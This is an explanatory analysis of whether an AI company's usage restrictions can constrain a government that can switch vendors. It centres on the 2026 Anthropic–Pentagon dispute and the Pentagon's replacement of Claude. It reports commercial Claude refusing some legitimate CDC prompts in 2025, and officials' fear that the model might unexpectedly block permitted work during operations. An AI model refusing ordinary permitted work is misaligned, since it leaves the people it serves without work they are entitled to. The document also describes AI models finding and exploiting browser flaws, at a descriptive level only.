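# Can an AI Company's Refusal Constrain a Government That Can Buy Elsewhere?

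## What a vendor's refusal is, and when a government can get round it

Some companies that build large AI models and sell them to governments forbid certain uses in their terms. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the model Claude, kept its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons in its dealings with the US Department of Defense, and the department turned to other vendors. Does such a refusal stop a government from doing anything if the government can buy elsewhere?

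A *usage restriction* is a term in a vendor's policy or contract that forbids certain uses of its model. A *unilateral refusal* is one vendor's independent decision not to supply its model to a certain customer or for a certain use. A *joint refusal* is an agreement among several vendors to do the same. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted contracts without usage restrictions. In a January strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an *"any lawful use" clause* into every contract for AI services within 180 days. This clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no added limits from the vendor.

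Two days after Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum, its chief executive explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind the technology: the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models are too unreliable for weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. Better models would therefore remove much of the objection to weapons but strengthen the objection to surveillance. Both harms could come about through anyone's model, which is why the supply of other models matters so much.

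### How a vendor imposes a restriction

The public first sees a restriction in a published policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to design weapons or to track people without their consent. It also lets the company tailor the restrictions by contract to a government customer's mission and legal authorities, so for a government the published list is more of a starting point for negotiation.

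The 2026 dispute was about contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for Pentagon work already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and Anthropic eventually agreed to drop nearly all restrictions except the two bans. The court described these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly what the Pentagon did with Claude. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein told Metz, in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, that a breach may not be obvious and that a vendor that discovers one can at most cancel the service and sue for damages. A contractual ban therefore depends mostly on the customer's good faith or its wish to keep the vendor.

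A vendor can also limit use without relying on the customer's promises, by training the model to decline certain requests and adding filters that watch for harmful activity and sometimes block it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon used a separate version, Claude Gov, whose monitoring tool only records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, chose a more intrusive design. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a model that runs only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and updates, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. Hosting the model gives a vendor some chance of noticing a forbidden use, but Metz noted that such guardrails do not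 always work as designed.

Finally, a vendor can withdraw service. Amodei said that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Withdrawal works quickly when the customer reaches the model through the vendor's own servers. It is much less effective against a copy already inside a government's network. The California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed Claude model, which stays the same until someone replaces it. In a parallel case in September 2026, the majority at the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude through the training of each new version and that the Pentagon cannot run old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The two observations are compatible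 because a vendor has little control over the copy in use but considerable control over the next version.

### Four ways round a restriction

Each of these instruments governs only the vendor's own model. A *substitute* is any model or system the government could use in place of the one refused. A government can get one from a rival vendor, an open-weight release, its own developers, or a contractor that supplies any of these.

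The Pentagon first turned to rival vendors. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that the department had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the deadline he had set. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by May 1 eight companies had signed agreements to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Google's contract gives the company no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

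Switching to a rival gets a government round a vendor's refusal only if the rival's terms permit the refused use. OpenAI said it shared both of Anthropic's red lines. Its contract allows "all lawful purposes", and an amendment of March 2 rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. Legal experts cited by Metz thought this might still let the Pentagon analyze Americans' data that it had collected inadvertently while monitoring foreigners. The Pentagon did find a vendor that accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause, but it is disputed how much of what Anthropic refused it actually obtained from OpenAI.

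An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, can be downloaded and run without the maker's involvement. The maker therefore cannot cut off access or see how the model is used. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in May that the department had signed up open-source suppliers as well as sellers of proprietary models, and called this "a new effort", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

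A government can also build its own system. No outside vendor's policy then applies to the model, but the government has to find the chips, data and engineers. In his January memorandum, Hegseth promised substantial investment in computing capacity and counted two decades of operational data among America's advantages. But he relied on vendors for the models, and wanted their latest releases in service within 30 days.

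The remaining route is through an *integrator*, a contractor that builds vendors' models into a government system. Palantir, a data analytics company, is the main example, and Metz attributes Claude's wide use in the Pentagon to Anthropic's partnership with it. An integrator has to agree to the vendor's policy itself, so it passes the vendor's restrictions along. But it also owns the software around the model, and may be able to switch to another model without changing the screens users see. Hegseth's memorandum encouraged this by requiring new AI systems to have modular interfaces, so that third parties can replace components without the main contractor's help.

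All four routes require *accreditation*, the official security approval a system needs before it may run on a government network. The Pentagon grades those networks by impact level. *Impact Level 6* (IL6) covers secret data. Breaking Defense describes *Impact Level 7* (IL7) as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Vetting can be slow. Anthropic's clearance to support classified projects took 18 months.

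This explains an apparent contradiction in what officials said in February. Several American companies had a *frontier model*, one of the most capable models available, but Claude was the only one in use on the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were in use only on unclassified ones. A senior official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that replacing Claude quickly would be hard, because the other companies "are just behind" in specialized government applications. That lag is a *capability gap*, which is how far the best available substitute trails the refused model, in test scores or in months. The Pentagon had plenty of vendors but no ready substitute for classified work. The shortage was temporary. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*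 that the classified migration was nearly complete by September.

### When it pays to switch

We can combine these considerations in a simple rule. Suppose for now that the government must choose a single vendor. Let *v* be the value of the leading model for the work its vendor permits, and *u* the value it would have for the forbidden use if the vendor allowed it. Let *s*, from 0 to 1, be the quality of the best substitute relative to the leading model, so that a substitute with *s* = 0.9 delivers nine tenths of the value. Let *C* be the *switching cost*, which is the money, time and lost work involved in moving from one model to another.

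If the government accepts the restriction, it gets *v*. If it switches, it can do both kinds of work, at the substitute's lower quality, and pays for the move: *s*(*v* + *u*) − *C*. It therefore accepts the restriction when

(1 − *s*)*v* + *C* ≥ *su*

The left side is what the government loses by leaving the vendor, which is some quality on all its permitted work plus the cost of the move. The right side is what it gains, which is the forbidden use, performed as well as the substitute can manage.

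This example uses invented figures of *v* = 100, *u* = 20 and *C* = 5. With a close substitute, *s* = 0.95, the government loses 5 + 5 = 10 by leaving and gains 19, so it switches. With a weaker one, *s* = 0.8, it loses 20 + 5 = 25 and gains 16, so it accepts the restriction. The break-even point is *s* = 0.875, so with these figures a vendor's refusal constrains the government only if the best substitute is worth at least an eighth less to it than the vendor's model.

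The permitted work is the main reason a refusal can hold. A government that depends on the leading model for many ordinary tasks loses a little on each of them when it leaves, and the total can outweigh one forbidden use that it wants quite badly. As *s* approaches 1, this protection disappears and only the switching cost remains, which in the example is 5, compared with 20 for the forbidden use.

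Hegseth touched on both sides of the inequality at the February 24 meeting. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", which are a reason to stay, and then mentioned the many other vendors, which make it easier to leave.

### Using two vendors at once

This analysis depends heavily on the assumption that a government uses a single vendor, and governments have little reason to limit themselves to one. *Multi-sourcing* means using several vendors at once, each for the uses it permits. The government keeps the leading model for permitted work and buys a substitute only for the forbidden use. It then gets *v* + *su*, less the added cost of running a second model.

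If that added cost is also 5, then at *s* = 0.8, where the government would have accepted the restriction under the single-vendor rule, it now gets 100 + 16 − 5 = 111. That is 11 more than it gets by accepting, so the leading vendor's restriction doesn't prevent anything.

| The government's choice | Value at *s* = 0.95 | Value at *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the restriction | 100 | 100 |
| Switch entirely to the substitute | 109 | 91 |
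| Use both models | 114 | 111 |

Using both models is the best choice in either column. The leading model's quality on permitted work no longer affects the comparison, because the government keeps that model whatever it does about the forbidden use. The choice depends only on whether *su* exceeds the added cost. With these numbers, a substitute a little over a quarter as good as the leading model would be enough.

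A refusal therefore blocks a use only if that use itself needs the refused model, however much better the model is at other tasks. Using a single *s* for every task hides this, because a substitute may be nearly as good at summarizing reports and close to useless at some harder task. If the substitute's quality at the forbidden task is only 0.2, the use is worth 4, less than the 5 it costs to add a second model, and the refusal holds.

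A vendor could in principle respond by selling only to governments that give up the forbidden use with every company's models. At *s* = 0.8, that would restore the choice between 100 and 91. Anthropic's restrictions, however, covered only Claude, and Amodei offered to keep supplying the Pentagon on the proposed terms for as long as necessary and to help it move to another provider.

### What the rule leaves out

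By this arithmetic, the Pentagon should have kept Claude for permitted work and bought the rest elsewhere. It removed Claude entirely, most likely because it objected to the restrictions on principle. Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and President Trump wrote that such decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief. Anthropic replied that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. The calculation can include this objection as a value *p* that a government places on having no restricted vendor. At *s* = 0.8, keeping Claude for permitted work is worth 111 and replacing it entirely is worth 91, so the government replaces it once *p* exceeds 20, the full value of the forbidden use.

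Part of the objection was practical. The senior official who spoke to Axios complained about a large gray area around the two bans, and said the Pentagon could not work with a vendor if it had to negotiate individual cases or if Claude might unexpectedly block something. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had talked about the Pentagon calling them in real time to request an exception. If that is how a restriction works, the government loses more than *u*, because some of the permitted work also becomes less dependable.

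The law determines what "any lawful use" covers, so a statute against the surveillance that Amodei described would exclude that use for every vendor that signs the clause. Unlike an ordinary customer, a government can also compel or punish a vendor. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, and to label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. He carried out the second threat under two statutes. The California court set aside one designation in August 2026 as unlawful retaliation. The D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The rule covers only the government's costs, but penalties like these change what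 vendors are willing to refuse. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Political motives fit the rule even less well. Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon should simply have canceled the contract and walked away. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Metz that the Pentagon seemed to dislike Anthropic's "general political vibe", and the California court concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and told him they were "very close". An administration that wants a public fight may give up more to get one than any forbidden use is worth, while another might accept a restriction to avoid one.

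The rule's result can also change over time. If the substitute in the example improves from 0.8 to 0.9, a single-vendor government that would have accepted the restriction now switches, because the comparison becomes 15 against 18. Once it has paid to make its systems work with several models, *C* is smaller in every later dispute, including any with its new vendor.

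## Which government uses need the strongest models

Whether a company's refusal blocks a government use depends on how well the best substitute does the job. Many government uses don't need a frontier model. The table ranks five kinds of use from least to most demanding.

| Use | Weakest model likely to be enough |
|---|---|
| Face recognition and drone guidance | A small specialized model that isn't a language model at all |
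| Matching records across databases | Ordinary statistical software, plus a small language model for messy entries |
| Sorting, translating and summarizing text | An open-weight model, often a small one |
| Long software projects done by AI agents | An open-weight model for some tasks, a frontier model for the hardest |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | An open-weight model for some known flaws, a frontier model for long attacks on well-defended targets |

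The order of the last two is debatable. Cyberattacks come last because the targets keep improving.

### Uses that small models can handle

Large language models that run in data centers are poorly suited to recognizing faces or guiding a drone to a vehicle. A face recognition system converts a photograph into a list of numbers and searches a database for similar lists. A drone that homes in on a vehicle has to recognize it in video quickly, using a small onboard chip and sometimes without a radio link. If Anthropic or OpenAI withholds its model, the government loses some help with writing the software or planning the mission, but it can still build either system.

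Record matching is older still, with statisticians linking files by name, birth date and address in the 1960s. Language models help with misspellings, free text and foreign scripts, and a small model can handle much of this. A government that wants to combine databases usually has more trouble getting the data than matching it.

The Pentagon mainly used Claude for text work. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn described the system as closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent. It turned large amounts of unstructured information into readable summaries and had no connection to weapons. Officials valued the Claude models of early 2026 for this work, so a model of that quality is enough, and a weaker one might be. The best open-weight models have since passed that level, and smaller ones follow soon after. In 2025,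 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) makes a judgment similar to the ranking above. It says that many tasks already can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. GDPx, a benchmark of the work where frontier models are most valuable, deliberately leaves out government as an industry but includes cybersecurity and software engineering. This selection reflects its designers' opinion about which work is worth the most money, and they did not test any government work.

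### Uses where stronger models matter

An AI agent that works on software for hours has to plan, run commands, and notice and recover from its mistakes. Weaker models fall behind quickly at this work. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing firm, added harder tasks to its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi's weights were not yet public, and the best models available to download were 26 points behind.

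Much of the difference came from a test of scientific research workflows, in which an agent completes a task only if it passes every check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the tasks, Kimi 34% and the best downloadable model 13%. On a test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept the agent's changes, the leading model scored 46% and the best open-weight model 28%. But Kimi had the highest score, 67%, on another test of work at a computer terminal. A government that needs an agent for one kind of work may therefore find a good substitute in a model that is weaker overall.

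For open-ended work, even the leading models may not be enough. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office and about as much background as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the closed models did best on well-defined coding and data analysis, while the open-weight ones struggled even there. Hong (2026) tried newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A vendor that refuses this kind of work is withholding an assistant that is useful but still needs supervision.

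The evidence on cyberattacks is better, because two governments have tested models for this use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they had no active defenders. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

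A model months behind the frontier can still do serious damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment with GLM-5.3. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this without human help for six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, and built webpages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. Epoch's researchers could not get it to do the same with Chrome. How strong a model an attacker needs therefore depends on the target, and a refusal by frontier vendors would protect Chrome users more than Firefox users.

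### How far behind the substitutes are

Epoch AI's latest general estimate, published in May 2026, is that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In cybersecurity the lag was longer, six to seven months in October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent count, based on when a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, which matters to a government that won't run Chinese models.

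The leading vendors are closer to one another. Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 on November 9, five points above the previous high. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so five points is roughly four months of progress. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score by November 17. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the lead at 169, and Google's best score was 166.

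The Artificial Analysis index shows a similar pattern for November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65, against a median of 40 for comparable models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. A government refused by one of these three companies can turn to another and lose very little general ability, but it loses considerably more if all three refuse.

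### Why the leverage expires

If a use becomes practical once a model reaches a certain score, the leading vendor's refusal can prevent that use only until the best available substitute reaches the same score some months later. With a four-month lag, a government that turns to an open-weight model in January can have roughly what the vendor refused it by May, and most government programs run for years. Getting the substitute approved for a secure network may take longer than the lag, as Anthropic's own 18-month clearance suggests.

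The vendor can keep its lead by releasing better models, but it has leverage only over uses that still need the latest one. Once a substitute summarizes intelligence reports well enough, the vendor regains little leverage over that use by releasing a model that does it much better.

Cyber operations are the main exception, because the capability they require keeps rising. Defenders use new models to find and fix flaws in their own systems, so an attacker with a six-month-old model faces targets that newer models have already checked. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. A government denied the newest models would stay behind for as long as the refusal lasted, even as its own models improved.

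Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones can also change. AISI put it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven in 2026, but warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April. One of the two was Claude Mythos Preview, from the model family that the NSA later bargained over with Anthropic. Six months after its jump, it still led the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, 165 to 160.

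### What it would cost to read everyone's records

Price matters as well as ability, especially for surveillance, which involves enormous volumes of text. Vendors charge by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. If each person in a population of 330 million generated 100 short records a day, such as payments, messages and location entries, and each record were 200 tokens long, the total would be 6.6 trillion tokens a day. These volumes are illustrative, not estimates of any real program.

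At an assumed small-model price of $0.10 per million tokens, reading everything once costs $660,000 a day, or about $240 million a year. Stronger models currently cost much more. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens, and both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8.

| Price per million input tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year | Cost per year after a 13-fold fall |
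|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (assumed small model) | $660,000 | $240 million | $19 million |
| $2 (GPT-6.2 Sol) | $13.2 million | $4.8 billion | $370 million |
| $8 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2) | $52.8 million | $19.3 billion | $1.5 billion |

The yearly estimate of $4.8 billion excludes the model's answers, storage, staff and the cost of obtaining the data. If GPT-6.2 Sol wrote ten tokens about each record, at its output price of $10 per million, the answers would raise the bill to about $6 billion.

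The last column uses a finding from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year. A 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. The cost falls fastest at first, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years after a model first reaches the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a lower general rate of five- to tenfold a year. Even at fivefold, the $4.8 billion would drop below $1 billion in a year.

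List prices of individual models don't fall this fast. GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as the version before it. To get the savings, a government has to keep switching to cheaper models as they match the quality of the one it uses. Benchmark questions are cleaner than bank records or intercepted messages, so the savings on real surveillance could be smaller.

Even so, a government that can't afford to read everything with today's GPT-6.2 Sol could probably afford the same quality within a year or two. By then open-weight models should offer that quality too, so no vendor could stop the government by refusing.

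### Do vendors forbid the uses that need them least?

In the 2026 dispute, the uses Anthropic refused to support were mostly ones that depend less on the strongest models. Mass surveillance consists largely of matching records, recognizing faces and sorting text, and autonomous weapons rely largely on guidance and image recognition. All of these are in the top three rows of the ranking. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, which are at the bottom, where losing access to Claude would have hurt the Pentagon the most.

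This does not always hold. Anthropic's public policy also forbids customers from using its models to design weapons, and some of that work could well need a very strong model. Vendors choose restrictions based on the harm they fear, and there is no reason to expect the most harmful uses to be the easiest to move to another model.

A good reply to the argument as it applies to surveillance is that sorting records one at a time is only the first stage. The next is to assemble them into the picture of a person's life that worried Amodei, and a stronger model may notice connections that a weaker one misses. At the volumes assumed above, one person's records for a month come to 600,000 tokens. Fable 5.2 can take in a million tokens at once, so it could read the whole month together for $4.80. Doing this for 100,000 people would cost $480,000 a month, which almost any government could afford.

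It is uncertain how much better a frontier model would be at piecing together a stranger's life. The closest evidence comes from the research workflows described earlier and from difficult exam questions, on which Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi 37%. Both suggest a real advantage in complicated reasoning, but neither involves this task.

A government could combine the two kinds of model, using a small one to screen every record for $240 million a year and a frontier model to reread the most suspicious 1% for about $190 million more. But this would miss people whose records are revealing only in combination, because the small model would never pass them on. A frontier vendor's refusal therefore withholds part of a surveillance program, probably the most intrusive part, until substitutes catch up.

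The other reply is that a better model should make fewer mistakes. A system that wrongly flags one person in a thousand would flag 330,000 innocent people in a population of 330 million, and in targeting, a single mistake can kill someone. But even the best models are unreliable in some respects. Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer to a factual question, and GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons would rule out frontier models as well as their substitutes.

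The strength of this reply depends on how much the government cares about avoiding errors. A government that wants few false accusations or mistaken strikes has a strong reason to want the best model, and may wait if the company refuses to provide it. A government that tolerates errors can use a weaker model instead, in which case the refusal exposes the people it was meant to protect to a less accurate system.

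## The cost of switching: how the Pentagon replaced Claude

A government that has found a good enough substitute still has to put it into use, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude in 2026. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", but the whole move took about seven months because the Pentagon also had to approve the new models for its networks and redo work that its staff and contractors had built around Claude.

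### How a model gets permission to run

A system can run on a Pentagon network only after a senior official signs an *authority to operate*, which means the official has reviewed and accepted the system's remaining security risks. This official usually comes from the military service or agency responsible for the system. Before the official signs, the system's owner determines how sensitive its data are and adds the required protections, such as access controls, encryption and activity logs. Assessors then test the protections and list any weaknesses. The approval applies to one system in one setting. It usually expires after a few years, and a major change may require another review.

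Most vendors deliver their models through cloud services, which need their own approvals. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by the General Services Administration, lets agencies reuse one security review of a cloud service instead of each conducting its own. Its strictest level, High, is for unclassified data whose loss could cause severe harm. The Pentagon adds requirements, and its Defense Information Systems Agency authorizes cloud services by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5, just below the secret level, cover sensitive but unclassified information.

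Claude went through these steps in an unusual order. It reached classified networks first, in late 2024, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) described in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). The General Services Administration and the Pentagon approved it for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 only in June 2025.

The company and each new model also have to pass checks. The 18 months of vetting mentioned earlier were for a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency grants to a company, not to its software. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new version of Claude before it enters service, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with that of baseline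 models and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests.

How long this takes depends mostly on how much a newcomer can reuse. A company with no clearance and no approved cloud may need years. A company that already has both mainly needs its model tested and the surrounding system reviewed. Claude benefited from such reuse. A defense official told Defense One, in *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to deploy on AWS, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud program. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, while xAI worked with Oracle and OpenAI mainly with Microsoft.

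### The work around the model

Once a replacement has its approvals, engineers have to reconnect it to the data. Defense One's sources said that operators would have to reconfigure the model's inputs and rethink how they shared data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. A switch by one organization can create work for others that have no dispute with the vendor.

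A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so prompts need rewriting after a switch. The Pentagon saw this when it tested replacements for Claude with 25 heavy users of its AI tools from five regional commands. A senior official said the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that testers got better results by varying the wording for each model, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026).

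Many of these prompts are built into software such as the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven contained prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A workflow is a series of automated tasks, such as collecting new reports, extracting the places they mention and drafting a summary. One source told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven as well as replace the model.

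Agents are harder to move to a new model, because the model chooses each next step and a new one may choose differently at any point. Pentagon developers had built agents to sift through large amounts of data and expected to lose them. This probably affected developers more than commanders, since the Pentagon used Claude on classified networks largely as a chatbot.

The Pentagon then has to test the outputs again. Summaries are difficult to test because they have no single right answer. An analyst can give the old and new models the same hundred reports and count the important facts each one leaves out, but someone has to read all the reports first. Even if the replacement makes fewer mistakes overall, it may make some that nobody has learned to check for.

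The same problem makes retraining slow. Staff who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers needed checking. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that early in the switch she worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. People might keep checking for Claude's errors while the new model made different ones.

Even a short period of relearning is expensive when a system has so many users. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If each of them loses five hours to the change, and an hour of their time costs $80, the total is 500,000 hours, or $40 million. Both assumptions are invented, and some of these people may never have used the language model in Maven. But $40 million is a fifth of the most that Anthropic could have earned from its main Pentagon contract,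 and it excludes engineering costs.

### From the contract to the phase-out

In July 2025, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received contracts of the same size. The Pentagon therefore depended on Claude for classified work because of how it had deployed the models, not because it lacked contracts with other vendors.

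Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he recognized the problem after the January 2026 raid in Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation. The company called the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if Claude refused a request during the next operation. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), he called this a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders. He also acknowledged that Anthropic was "deeply embedded" in the department and that its rivals had been less aggressive about sending engineers to work alongside customers.

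On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to do so. Some civilian agencies needed only hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Dropping a model can be easy, but the Pentagon was using Claude in its war with Iran, so it needed a working replacement first.

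The Pentagon began testing alternatives to Claude at the start of March. On March 17, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to other products (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On May 1, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then included xAI, were among the companies that signed agreements for classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026).

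Hegseth's six-month deadline, originally August 27, moved twice. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, until September 2. A nearly identical memo on April 2 restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) adds that the Air Force took until May 21 to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Much of the seven months therefore went to administration rather than engineering.

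Contractors had to find Claude before they could remove it. On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Claude. Breaking Defense noted that even compiling an accurate inventory could be complicated.

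Davies could grant exemptions only for critical missions with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Each request had to include a plan for reducing the risk.

The August and September court rulings differed on the blacklisting, but neither required the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. The California court expressly left the department free to choose another vendor and lawfully end its contracts, while the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

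The lawsuits still affected the pace of the phase-out. In March, the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay it in the hope of a settlement. Contractors had to choose between committing to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. A customer that expects to return to Claude has good reason to put off the most expensive rebuilding.

### What users lost, and what they gained

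The clearest accounts of lost work come from the first weeks. An official told Air Force Times that staff who had used Claude to query large datasets were in some cases doing it by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers lost access to Claude Code. An IT contractor said career technology staff hated the decision because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor also complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement while they kept building workflows with Claude.

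These people spoke anonymously, and some had a professional interest in the old system. They also made their complaints when the replacements were barely in place. The complaints are good evidence that the transition disrupted work, but they don't show much about how well the new models performed once people had adapted to them.

By September, Michael was giving a very different account. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. The anonymous senior official who described the tests had also said in May that heavy users objected less than expected to trying other models, though some had initially thought they would prefer Claude.

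Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and neither official published any scores. The comparison may also have favored the newcomers. If the Pentagon stopped installing new versions of Claude after February, its users were comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude model at least six months old. Their preference would then be evidence of how quickly models improve, not of which company had the better one. This hardly matters to the Pentagon, because a rival's later model can make up for the quality the Pentagon lost when it switched.

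One official described a much larger loss. At home, with a paid Claude subscription, this person could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the Pentagon's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, which couldn't connect to an email inbox or let users build agents. Claude would have had the same limits there, so the twelvefold difference comes mostly from working on restricted systems.

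### When did Claude leave Maven?

On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all of the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago". But BBC sources reported that Claude was still in Maven in late September.

In late May, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star still described the military as relying heavily on Claude in Maven for its operations against Iran. If that was accurate, and the move away from Claude was months old by September 10, as Michael's account indicates, it must have happened in about June or July.

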